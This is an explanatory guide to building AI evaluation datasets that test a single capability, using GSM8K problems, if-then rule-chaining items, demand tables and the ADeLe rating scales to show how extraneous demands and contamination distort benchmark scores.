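# How to build evaluation datasets that test one capability at a time

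## What it means for a test item to isolate one capability

An evaluation dataset, or benchmark, is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI system to measure what it can do. The score is usually the share of answers that match a key. People usually treat the score as evidence of a more general skill, such as reasoning, but this is justified only to the extent that answering the questions correctly depends on that skill.

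GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, shows how loose the link can be between a test item and the capability it is meant to measure. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) offered the set as a way to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, and many others have since used it as a test of reasoning.

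One of the problems concerns Beth, who bakes "4, 2 dozen batches of cookies" in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, a dozen is 12, so there are 96 cookies and each person gets 6. The reasoning lies in seeing which quantities to combine and how. But a solver must also make sense of a clumsy phrase, know what a dozen is, multiply and divide without slipping, and give the result in a form that the scoring program recognises. Here are five invented ways to fail:

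| What goes wrong | Calculation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads "4, 2 dozen" as 42 dozen | 42 × 12 ÷ 16 | 31.5 |
| Takes a dozen to be 10 | 4 × 2 × 10 ÷ 16 | 5 |
| Multiplies by the number of people instead of dividing | 96 × 16 | 1,536 |
| Plans correctly, slips in the last division | 96 ÷ 16 | 5 |
| Makes no mistake, but answers in words | 96 ÷ 16 | half a dozen |

All five replies score zero under a rule that accepts only the number 6, but only the third comes from bad reasoning about the problem. Two different mistakes lead to the answer 5, so a grader who sees a 5 still can't tell which mistake produced it.

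Cobbe and colleagues found that their models often made arithmetic mistakes, so they trained the models to mark each calculation and let a calculator fill in the result. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, left the arithmetic to the models and scored their answers by exact match. Two GSM8K scores can therefore differ because one system had a calculator.

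*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) tests setting up the expression that solves a math word problem separately from computing its value. Models answered one- and two-step GSM8K problems without writing out any working. In one version they had only to give the expression; in another they received the expression and had only to compute it. They made consistently fewer errors in setting up the expression than in computing it. A correct final answer needs both skills, so a low score on the original problems may be weak evidence of poor reasoning. Suppose a system sets up the right expression 90% of the time and computes correctly 50% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, the same as a system with those two rates reversed.

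### The terms

An *item* is one question or task together with its instructions, answer format and scoring rule. The definition includes the last three because they change what a system has to do. For example, when Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its score on the same GSM8K word problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

The *target operation* is the single capability that the designer wants an item to test, defined narrowly enough to observe. "Reasoning" is too broad, while "choosing the calculations that lead from the stated quantities to the requested one" is closer. A *demand* is anything a system must know or be able to do to answer the item correctly, and an *extraneous demand* is any demand other than the target operation. Which demands are extraneous depends on the target. If the item about Beth's batches is meant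 to test arithmetic, the division is the target operation and understanding the story is an extraneous demand.

A *confound* is a factor that raises or lowers scores and that people could mistake for the target operation. An extraneous demand is a confound only if it affects scores. For example, requiring systems to know what a dozen is makes no difference if every system in the comparison knows it. Confounds also include factors that are not demands, such as *contamination*, which is a system's exposure to test items, their answers or close equivalents before or during the test. Contamination lets a system succeed without doing what the item was supposed to require.

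*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about a capability. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* gives a stricter, causal definition, which requires that the capability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Scores alone can't establish this, because different causes can produce identical scores, so in practice the case rests on accumulated evidence. Validity also belongs to a claim, not to a dataset. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation to logical reasoning.

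Two more terms describe a whole set of items. *Sensitivity* is how well the set's scores respond to differences in the target operation, which requires items at several levels of it. If every problem took two easy steps, a system that could manage two and a system that could manage eight would score alike. *Specificity* is how far the set avoids depending on capabilities other than the target. (Doctors use the same two words for how often a test catches the sick and clears the healthy, which is a different matter.)

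Existing benchmarks often require capabilities they aren't meant to test and cover too narrow a range of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales of demand, each running from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence on several other scales. Three sets meant to test reasoning about time covered only a narrow band of difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same project, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a demanding one.

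Zhou and colleagues also found very few items that placed a demand on only one scale, which limits what "isolate" can mean. Even the simplest logic puzzle requires reading and replying. In practice, an item isolates a capability when its other demands are low enough for the systems under test that whether they succeed depends on the target operation. The same item may therefore isolate deduction in a strong model but mostly test reading in a weak one.

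### Two ways a score misleads

A score can be too low because an extraneous demand hides a capability that the system has. In GSM8K, arithmetic hides reasoning ability, and a strict answer format can hide almost any capability. Requiring many correct answers in one item can have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such items (0.95 to the tenth power), even though the individual sums are no harder.

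A score can also be too high because models can answer the items correctly through a shortcut, without using the capability. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an imaginary coding benchmark whose builders copied the items from a popular programming-tutorial site. The rankings are stable across runs and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top models are exactly those that were trained on the site. Adding more items from the same site or tightening the error bars would only make the benchmark a more precise measure of memorisation.

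GSM8K has probably suffered from something similar. Bean and colleagues point to significant drops in performance on newly written problems of the same kind, and think contamination has likely contributed to the rise in scores over the years. Guessing is a cruder shortcut, which gets a four-option question right 25% of the time on average. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some model solutions reached the correct number through flawed reasoning, which checking only the number cannot detect. A dataset can both hide abilities a model has and credit it with abilities it lacks, so a middling average may reflect a mixture of the two.

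It is hard to measure how much such factors affect results across ordinary benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which items a given system would get right, using just three features: how unusual the item is, how long it would take a competent person, and how hard it is to guess. Averaged over 15 language models, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 84% when using all 19 features. Some of that predictive power probably comes from demands measured by the other scales, because longer and more unusual items also tend to score higher on those.

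### How benchmark builders work now

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names three ways to get items for one target operation. *Reusing* means taking existing items unchanged. *Reforming* means changing existing items so that they call on the target operation or drop an extraneous demand. *Recreating* means writing or generating new items where no existing ones serve. Cui and colleagues used all three to build the CogEval dataset.

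Bean and colleagues reviewed wider practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. On a sample of 50 hand-labelled papers, this screening reached an F1 score of 84% (F1 accounts for both papers wrongly kept and papers wrongly dropped). Twenty-nine expert reviewers went through the 522 and kept 445.

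One reviewer coded each paper with a fixed questionnaire on the capability or behaviour under test, the tasks, the scoring and the authors' claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto a shorter list of options. To check how far the results depended on who did the reading, two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers. Over 30 questions they agreed 68.1% of the time on average. Some agreement happens by luck, and the Brennan–Prediger kappa corrects for it:

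$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $k$ is the number of possible answers, so random picking gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate.

Of the benchmarks, 43.3% contain new items their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reuse data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% contain items generated with language models. These shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks drew on a single source. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

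The 53.4% figure is unreliable because two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only 54% of the time (kappa 0.305), and because the count includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The low figure for statistics matters because, without an error estimate, readers can't tell whether one system's two-point lead over another is more than luck. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice better than industry practice.

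Of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, the most relevant to isolating a capability is to measure only the phenomenon, their word for whatever the benchmark is about. In practice, this means finding the other abilities that the task requires, testing them separately, and using the results to interpret the main score. If the questions need world knowledge that the benchmark does not aim to measure, they recommend testing that knowledge first and adjusting the score so that gaps in it do not count against the system. If answers must come in a specific format, as in 21.1% of the benchmarks, they recommend testing the formatting by itself and allowing retries. They also recommend checking for extraction errors if a language model extracts the answers from longer replies.

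For GSM8K, they suggest letting a system answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. In Beth's problem, (4 × 2 × 12) / 16 would earn full marks. The item would no longer test calculation, but it would add the small demand of writing a well-formed expression, and the system would still need to know that a dozen is 12.

### What a single-capability test is for

Isolating one capability helps diagnose failures. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability, the only one below the item's demand. An average score over mixed items cannot support that kind of explanation. *SMART* (2026) tested separate dimensions of mathematical problem solving in 22 models and found substantial discrepancies between them.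 Developers can use such results to decide what to fix. For example, a model that sets up problems well but computes badly may need a calculator more than further practice on word problems.

Single-capability tests can also support a claim about a risky ability, for instance that a system cannot find exploitable flaws in software. Underestimating such an ability can do far more harm than overestimating it. If the test requires a report in a strict format, a system that finds the flaw but gets the format wrong will receive a reassuringly low score, even though people who don't need that format could still use the ability. A system that has merely memorised a published flaw looks more capable than it is, which may lead to needless restrictions.

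Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues as an example of a clear definition guiding task design. Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models seldom produced. The models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to do so on any given try, so a test with one attempt per item could easily have missed that ability.

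Single-capability tests don't replace testing a whole system in use. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that scores 95% on medical textbook questions, which may predict very little about how it handles the noisier, more ambiguous questions of a clinic. Cui and colleagues argue that testing one task at a time also fails to show how abilities interact. Their example is planning a week in Kyoto on a fixed budget, which requires recall, arithmetic and breaking down goals. A system could pass a separate test of each and still lose track of the budget partway through the week. A deployed system may also have a calculator, a search engine or a person checking its work, which a single-capability test often leaves out on purpose.

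## Defining the target operation and listing every other demand

Before anyone collects items for a single-capability dataset, the designer writes an operational definition of the target, which states what a system receives, what it must do and what observable result counts as success. The designer then lists things that do not count as the capability even when they lead to the right answer. After drafting an item, the designer lists every demand it makes and marks each one as target, permitted or forbidden. A permitted demand is an extraneous one that nearly all the systems under test can meet, such as reading a short sentence. A forbidden demand is one that the item must not require or allow as another way to reach the answer.

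### Writing the definition

Suppose the target is deduction. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe it as reasoning from general statements to "a logically guaranteed conclusion". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities.) Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, add that deduction takes a grasp of concepts such as "not", "and", "or" and "all". A score based on either definition would be hard to interpret, because a system may follow chains of "if" well and stumble over "not". A narrower target is chaining stated if-then rules:

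> The system receives a few if-then rules in plain English and a possible conclusion, and must say whether the conclusion follows. Every "yes" answer requires at least two rules, where the result of one is the condition of the next. Every "no" answer comes from a chain with a missing link.

The target operation doesn't include already knowing that the conclusion is true, judging whether the rules are true, working out a general rule from examples (induction), or picking the most likely explanation for some facts (abduction). Burnell and colleagues list induction and abduction separately because their results are uncertain.

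*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) argues that a benchmark task is valuable to the extent that it tests one chosen ability "(and nothing else)", and that the claim that it does so is more valuable when it names the ability precisely. Saying that a task involves the ability to do that task is uninformative because it is always true. The claim that an item requires chaining two stated rules could be false, for instance if systems still answer the item correctly without one of the rules.

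The draft item "All mammals are warm-blooded; whales are mammals; are whales warm-blooded?" has the right form for testing whether a system can chain rules, because each statement works as a rule: if something is a whale, it is a mammal, and if it is a mammal, it is warm-blooded. Two questions help to find the item's other demands. How could a system that can chain rules still get it wrong? It might misread a sentence, or reply "Yes, because whales are mammals" when the scoring program accepts only one word. How could a system that can't chain rules get it right? It might guess, or already know that whales are warm-blooded. The wording makes this problem worse, because the question is about whales and not about what follows from the two statements.

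Published items can also have hidden demands. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate deduction with a puzzle in which David knows Jack, and Jack knows David's friend Ms. Lin. Those who know Jack have a master's degree, and those who know Ms. Lin are from Shanghai. The solver must name the person who fits both descriptions. The answer is David, but only if the solver assumes that David knows his own friend. The puzzle doesn't state this, so it requires a little common sense as well as deduction.

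The definition should also cover tools. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of memory for historical events measures only the ability to search if the system can look the events up. Similarly, a system that can run code could pass the if-then rules to a logic program, and the test would then mainly require translating English into code. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems with their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside and its parts may be hard to separate. If the designer can switch tools off, the test will measure rule chaining more clearly.

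### Linking the definition to items and scores

A benchmark can define a capability well and still have items or scoring that have little to do with that definition. Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design requires designers to justify each link between the definition, the items and the scoring. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from a framework for educational tests, which treats testing as gathering evidence about what students can do. The designer begins with the intended use: which systems the benchmark is for, who will read the results and what they will do with them. The designer then works through five modules, which the table fills in for the rule-chaining set.

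| Module | Choice for the rule-chaining set | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what to measure | Chaining two or more stated if-then rules | Two people who apply the definition to the same drafts agree |
| Content: the pool of items | Short lists of rules, each with one question | Systems stop answering "yes" when a needed rule is missing |
| Adaptation: how systems receive the task | The same instructions for all, no tools | Rewording the instructions barely changes scores |
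| Assembly: which items to use | Equal numbers of two-, three-, four- and five-rule chains | Repeated draws from the pool rank systems alike |
| Evidence: how to score replies and combine the scores | One point per correct reply, averaged for each chain length | People who read the replies agree with the scoring program |

For each module, the designer must describe the choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. For example, "These items test chaining because no single rule gives the answer" is a justification, which Liu and colleagues treat as a hypothesis. An experiment or a review by outside experts could support it. A worksheet covers these requirements in 20 questions. It also recommends asking how the capability differs from similar ones, which is the purpose of listing what does not count.

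Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for three well-known benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from real users; SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding datasets; and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They found plenty of description, less justification and very little support. SuperGLUE treats "causal reasoning" as part of general language understanding without defining it or explaining the connection. HELM reuses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without arguing that it is suitable, although it was not designed for that. When benchmark creators defended a scoring method at all, they usually said that it was standard or that earlier work had used it.

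Liu and colleagues examined three benchmarks using only the papers that introduced them, so they may have missed evidence published elsewhere. Filling in the worksheet doesn't make a justification true, and they warn that people may treat it as a checklist. The worksheet is most useful for exposing a link that nobody has thought about, such as the one between BoolQ and bias.

### Where to get a list of capabilities

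People who list demands from scratch tend to miss the ones they meet without effort. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) see this problem in O\*NET, a large American catalogue of occupations. Its list of skills concentrates on what distinguishes one worker from another and pays little attention to the basic abilities that all adults share but an AI system may lack. The researchers chose 18 such abilities, including working memory, as a basis for rating the demands of benchmark items. Designers can check draft items against a list like this.

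The best-known list of human cognitive abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. Psychologists built it mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The model puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities below those. The counts vary by version. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones, while *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives nine and about 70. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the model to AI by keeping ten broad areas and leaving out physical abilities such as movement and touch. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that borrowing an established theory prevents evaluators from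 quietly dropping an area after seeing that a system does badly in it.

Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. CogEval, the dataset by Cui and colleagues, uses a different list based on the ACT-R theory of human cognition.

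The DeepMind framework also requires tasks to target specific abilities. Developers should not have been able to train on the tasks, so the test items should ideally stay private. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty as well as in structure and format. Mixing multiple-choice with open questions, for example, helps because the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores. Each format adds demands beyond the target capability, but if a system does equally well at rule chaining in three formats, its score is unlikely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

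The two AGI frameworks classify mental abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) under reasoning, alongside deduction. Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition. Working memory is a broad area of its own in the first framework and an executive function in the second. For someone writing rule-chaining items, these differences matter less than the fact that both frameworks include working memory, because an item with 30 rules also tests the ability to keep track of them.

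### Do human categories fit AI systems?

A more serious objection is that both lists describe people. The CHC categories are based on how human test scores vary together, and AI systems' scores may group differently. Prunty and colleagues note that AI systems don't share our evolution, development or cognitive architecture. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* goes furthest, asking whether applying CHC to language models is an "ontological category error", meaning that the concepts belong to a different kind of thing.

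Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of how the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests group together. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as with people, but the four narrower groups of tests beneath this general tendency had no clear interpretation as abilities. Reynolds also cites preliminary work by Krakauer on four benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023–2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering appeared. Four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second dimension, but a structure that changes this much between generations of models is a poor basis for a permanent list of abilities.

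Burnell and colleagues reply that their taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, without making assumptions about how it does so. They concede that some human categories may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems have some abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it.

This reply works well for describing items, because whether a conclusion follows only from two rules together depends on the item, not on what happens inside the system. It works less well for broad claims. Calling a model "good at reasoning" suggests that if it can chain rules, it can also handle, say, analogies, and only data from AI systems can show whether that is true. Reynolds similarly distinguishes using CHC to help organise a test's content from showing that AI systems share the structure of human abilities. The builders of a dataset with a narrow target can therefore avoid much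 of the dispute, as long as they keep their claims equally narrow.

Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching would typically not count as reasoning, which is a distinction about how a system reaches its answer. But a system could say "yes" when asked whether whales are warm-blooded by either remembering the fact or deducing it, and the answer doesn't show which it did. The designer needs items on which memory and deduction lead to different answers, or on which memory doesn't help.

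### The demand table

Educational testers record demands in a table called a Q-matrix, which *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) traces to work by Tatsuoka in 1983. Items are in rows and demands are in columns. A cell is 1 if the item requires the demand and 0 if it doesn't. The whale item needs two rows, one for each way to solve it. The third row is for a simple reading question about the same two statements: "Which animals does the text call mammals?"

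| Item | Read the statements | Chain two rules | Know about whales | Reply in one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale item, solved from the rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whale item, solved from memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Status in this dataset** | permitted | target | forbidden | permitted |

The second row disqualifies the draft because it has a 0 under the target and a 1 under a forbidden demand. A correct answer is therefore no evidence of deduction, and the designer must change the item or drop it.

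The reading questions help separate failures of reading from failures of deduction. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) calls a Q-matrix complete if each demand has at least one item that requires only that demand. Completeness is necessary for consistently identifying which abilities a test-taker has. A set made up only of written deduction items can't be complete, because every item also requires reading. If a system can't read the statements, its failures aren't evidence about its deduction. But if it answers the reading questions almost perfectly in the required format and still fails the two-rule items, the likely cause is deduction.

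Filling in the table takes judgment. *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework* (2018) notes the concern that experts may overlook some demands or disagree about them. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that filling in the table by hand becomes impractical for benchmarks with thousands of varied items. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model label mathematics items using a list of 35 abilities. Experts reviewed the whole list but checked only a random 10% of the labels. Their table has separate columns for knowledge, such as algebra, and processes, such as solving a problem in several steps. The whale item shows why this separation is useful.

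Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, measured how good such labels are. They had GPT-4o mini name the skills that each of 9,523 items required, then grouped the answers into 100 skills. Three people with engineering degrees judged whether the item needed the skill in 780 skill-item pairs, and by majority vote they accepted 83.6%. This check could only find skills that the model had listed unnecessarily, not ones it had missed. Missed skills are the bigger danger for a single-capability dataset, because nobody will test for a demand that isn't listed.

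### How demands combine into a score

Once the demands are on paper, simple arithmetic shows how much each could matter. Suppose a system must meet all of them to get an item right, and that meeting one makes it no more or less likely to meet another. The chance of a correct answer is then the product of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{correct}) = p_{\text{reading}} \times p_{\text{deduction}} \times p_{\text{format}}$$

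*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) often combines demands by multiplying the probabilities of meeting each one. For example, suppose a rule-chaining item can't be answered from memory, and a system reads it correctly with probability 0.98, deduces correctly with probability 0.70 and follows the answer format with probability 0.80. Its expected score is 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.55. If a clearer instruction raises the format probability to 0.98, the score rises to 0.67, although the system deduces no better than before. Someone comparing the two scores could easily conclude that its reasoning had improved.

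The same formula can also be used to calculate the success rate for deduction from the overall success rate. If reading succeeds 98% of the time and formatting 80% in separate tests, dividing 0.55 by 0.98 × 0.80 gives 0.70 for deduction.

All this assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is often false. Long items, for example, may cause mistakes in both deduction and formatting. If every formatting failure falls on an item where the deduction has also failed, formatting doesn't lower the score any further, and the score is 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69. If every formatting failure instead spoils a correct deduction, perhaps because the system tends to add explanations to its correct answers, only 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 of the items pass both steps, and the score is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. The separate success rates are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the score on their own.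 It is safer to measure how often the format fails on the deduction items than to borrow a figure from another test.

The product also doesn't account for lucky guesses. On a yes/no item, a system that misreads the rules or makes a mistake in deduction can still guess correctly half the time. With the original figures, guessing would raise the score from 0.55 to about 0.67, the same as the improvement in formatting did. The DINA model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives each item a guess probability, the chance that someone who lacks a required skill answers correctly, and a slip probability, the chance that someone who has every required skill answers incorrectly.

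Multiplying is also wrong when one ability can make up for the lack of another. Testers call such demands compensatory. Demands are non-compensatory when a person must meet all of them, in which case, as *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix* (2010) explains, extra abilities can't replace a missing one. Arda and colleagues looked for both patterns in the results of 3,811 models. One item, about people trading books, required tracking both the order of events and who held which book. Models with both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% and 22% for models with only one skill and 10% for those with neither. This is close to the non-compensatory pattern, though having one skill still helped.

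Their compensatory example is less convincing. The item was labelled with two skills, keeping to a word count and adapting dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, those with only the Urdu skill 42%, those with both 93% and those with neither 12%. Arda and colleagues conclude that either skill is enough. But models with both skills did no better than those with only the word-count skill, so the item may hardly require Urdu and the label may be wrong.

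The whale item is clearly compensatory, because a system can either deduce the answer or remember it. Suppose the system above remembers that whales are warm-blooded with probability 0.95, independently of whether its deduction works. It fails at this step only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. Its expected score, leaving out lucky guesses, is 0.98 × 0.985 × 0.80 = 0.77. An otherwise identical system that can't deduce at all would score 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.74. Going from no deduction to fairly good deduction therefore raises the score on this item by three percentage points, a quarter of the gain from the clearer formatting instruction on the other item.

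## Reusing items from existing benchmarks

After writing down the target operation and the other demands, the designer can start collecting items. Cui and colleagues look for existing items first and create new ones only where data are lacking. Bean and colleagues prefer new items because reuse gives the designer less control over what the items require, and because systems are more likely to have seen reused items in training.

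Reusing items takes less work than writing new ones, since they come with answers and a scoring method, and existing benchmarks can supply thousands of them. Prunty and colleagues point out that experts must carefully construct a test that works for both people and AI systems, which is too slow for companies that need to profile many systems. Existing items often come with published results too, so the designer can compare a new system with older ones. If the designer keeps only some of the items, this comparison requires the older systems' results on each item, because a published average covers the full set.

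Writing new items lets the designer choose the number of rules, the wording and the answer format, and keep the items private. This control and privacy matter most when a lot depends on the score, as with a claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability. For most other purposes, it makes sense to search existing benchmarks first. If the search turns up no five-rule chains, for instance, the designer knows to write those.

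To reuse items from existing benchmarks, the designer searches for them by the capabilities they demand rather than by how they are labelled. The designer then rates each item's demands and keeps the items in which the target capability outweighs the others. Finally, the designer corrects the answer keys, checks the spread of difficulty and records what the selection left out.

### Searching by demand

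The obvious way to find items is to look for a dataset named after the capability. For *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) studied which mental abilities correlate with success in large question sets and in language games. They listed abilities and looked for one existing dataset for each. They found none for inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response), and they left out four social and emotional skills because people would have had to grade the answers. They concede that their tests may not measure the intended abilities in language models.

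For logical reasoning they chose LogiQA 2.0, a revised version of LogiQA. Zhou and colleagues found that the civil-service exam questions in an English version of the original also required considerable competence on many other scales; the only exceptions were spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The revised version may isolate logical reasoning better, but the label "logical reasoning" is not evidence that it does.

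Useful items can also have a different label from the one you would search for. The collection that Zhou and colleagues rated includes law-school admission questions labelled "analytical reasoning" and 1,055 puzzles about liars and truth-tellers labelled "suppositional reasoning". Someone looking for chains of if-then rules should read examples from both.

Labels are also a poor guide to difficulty. In the supplement to their 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues rated 12 well-known "reasoning" benchmarks. One was MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems that developers often cite as evidence that their models can reason. Most of its items were at levels 2 and 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning, and many relied on knowledge of formal mathematics and familiar methods. Another benchmark, RIMO, has one set of olympiad problems that require a numerical answer and another that require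 a proof. Its creators attributed lower scores on the proof problems to weaker mathematical reasoning, but those problems demanded only moderately more reasoning and notably more reading and writing.

### Rating the items

Zhou and colleagues call their collection of rated items ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Eleven of its 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Five cover knowledge: natural, social, applied and formal sciences, and everyday facts. The last two cover features that make an item harder without calling on any particular ability:

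- *Atypicality* is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, tests or on the internet. A low rating warns that systems may have memorised it.
- *Volume* reflects how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete the item. It rises with the logarithm of the time.

A nineteenth measure, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that guessing or following obvious cues gives a wrong answer. It is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options and close to 100 for a good open question. Zhou and colleagues group it with atypicality and volume as "extraneous" dimensions.

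Each rubric describes every level and gives three example items for each. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. A puzzle that links five categories with "all", "some" and "no" might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

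GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings by taking one rubric and one item at a time, reasoning step by step and assigning a level. People usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so they would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce as many. A designer with a narrow target needs far fewer ratings. One person could rate 1,000 candidate items on four scales in 40 to 80 hours, or a model could rate them while people check a sample.

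To test the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people to an item. They then met to settle large disagreements and took a majority vote on small ones. Their measure of agreement compares the variance of the ratings an item received, $s^2$, with the variance that random ratings would have:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

An agreement score of 1 means the ratings are identical, and anything above 0.7 generally counts as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before they met, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's. On individual scales, agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

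An average index of 0.86 is possible even if two raters are one level apart on most items. With six equally likely levels, random ratings have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.92. If two raters differ by exactly one level, the variance of their ratings is 0.5, and the index is 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. Ratings like these are precise enough to identify a logic question that requires a law degree, but not precise enough to reliably distinguish level 2 from level 3.

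Some disagreements were much larger. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0, while GPT-4o rated it at 4. The human raters may have counted the question as natural science, which has its own scale.

The choice of rating model mattered somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the people almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.83), and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed less well (0.74). Prunty and colleagues used two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate every item in their workplace study. On two of the 18 abilities, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.09 or less (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), so the researchers dropped those abilities. One of them was attention and inhibitory control. Momentè and colleagues had found no dataset for inhibitory control, so anyone who wants to test it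 will probably have to write new items.

The ratings carry information about what makes items hard. Using all 19 measures, the statistical model that predicts success ranked a success above a failure 84% of the time, compared with 73% using only GPT-4o's rating of each item's overall difficulty. On benchmarks the model wasn't trained on, the 84% fell to 75%.

ADeLe's logic scale is too broad for a narrow target such as chaining if-then rules, because it covers applying any rules, procedures or systematic steps to premises. The designer can use it to draw up a shortlist, but then needs to read the items and check them against the operational definition.

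### Keeping the items that the target dominates

Because items that make only one demand are rare, Zhou and colleagues use what they call a *dominant slice*. For a given target demand, they keep an item at level $l$ if it rates $l$ on that demand and no higher than $l$ on any of the other 17. The invented example below has logical reasoning as the target and shows only four demands, with "knowledge" standing for the highest of the five knowledge ratings.

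| Item | Logic | Reading | Knowledge | Volume | System's answer | In the slice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules about whales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | yes, level 1 |
| Two rules about made-up animals | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right | yes, level 2 |
| Argument in a long newspaper article | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | wrong | no |
| Four rules about coloured tokens | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | right | yes, level 3 |
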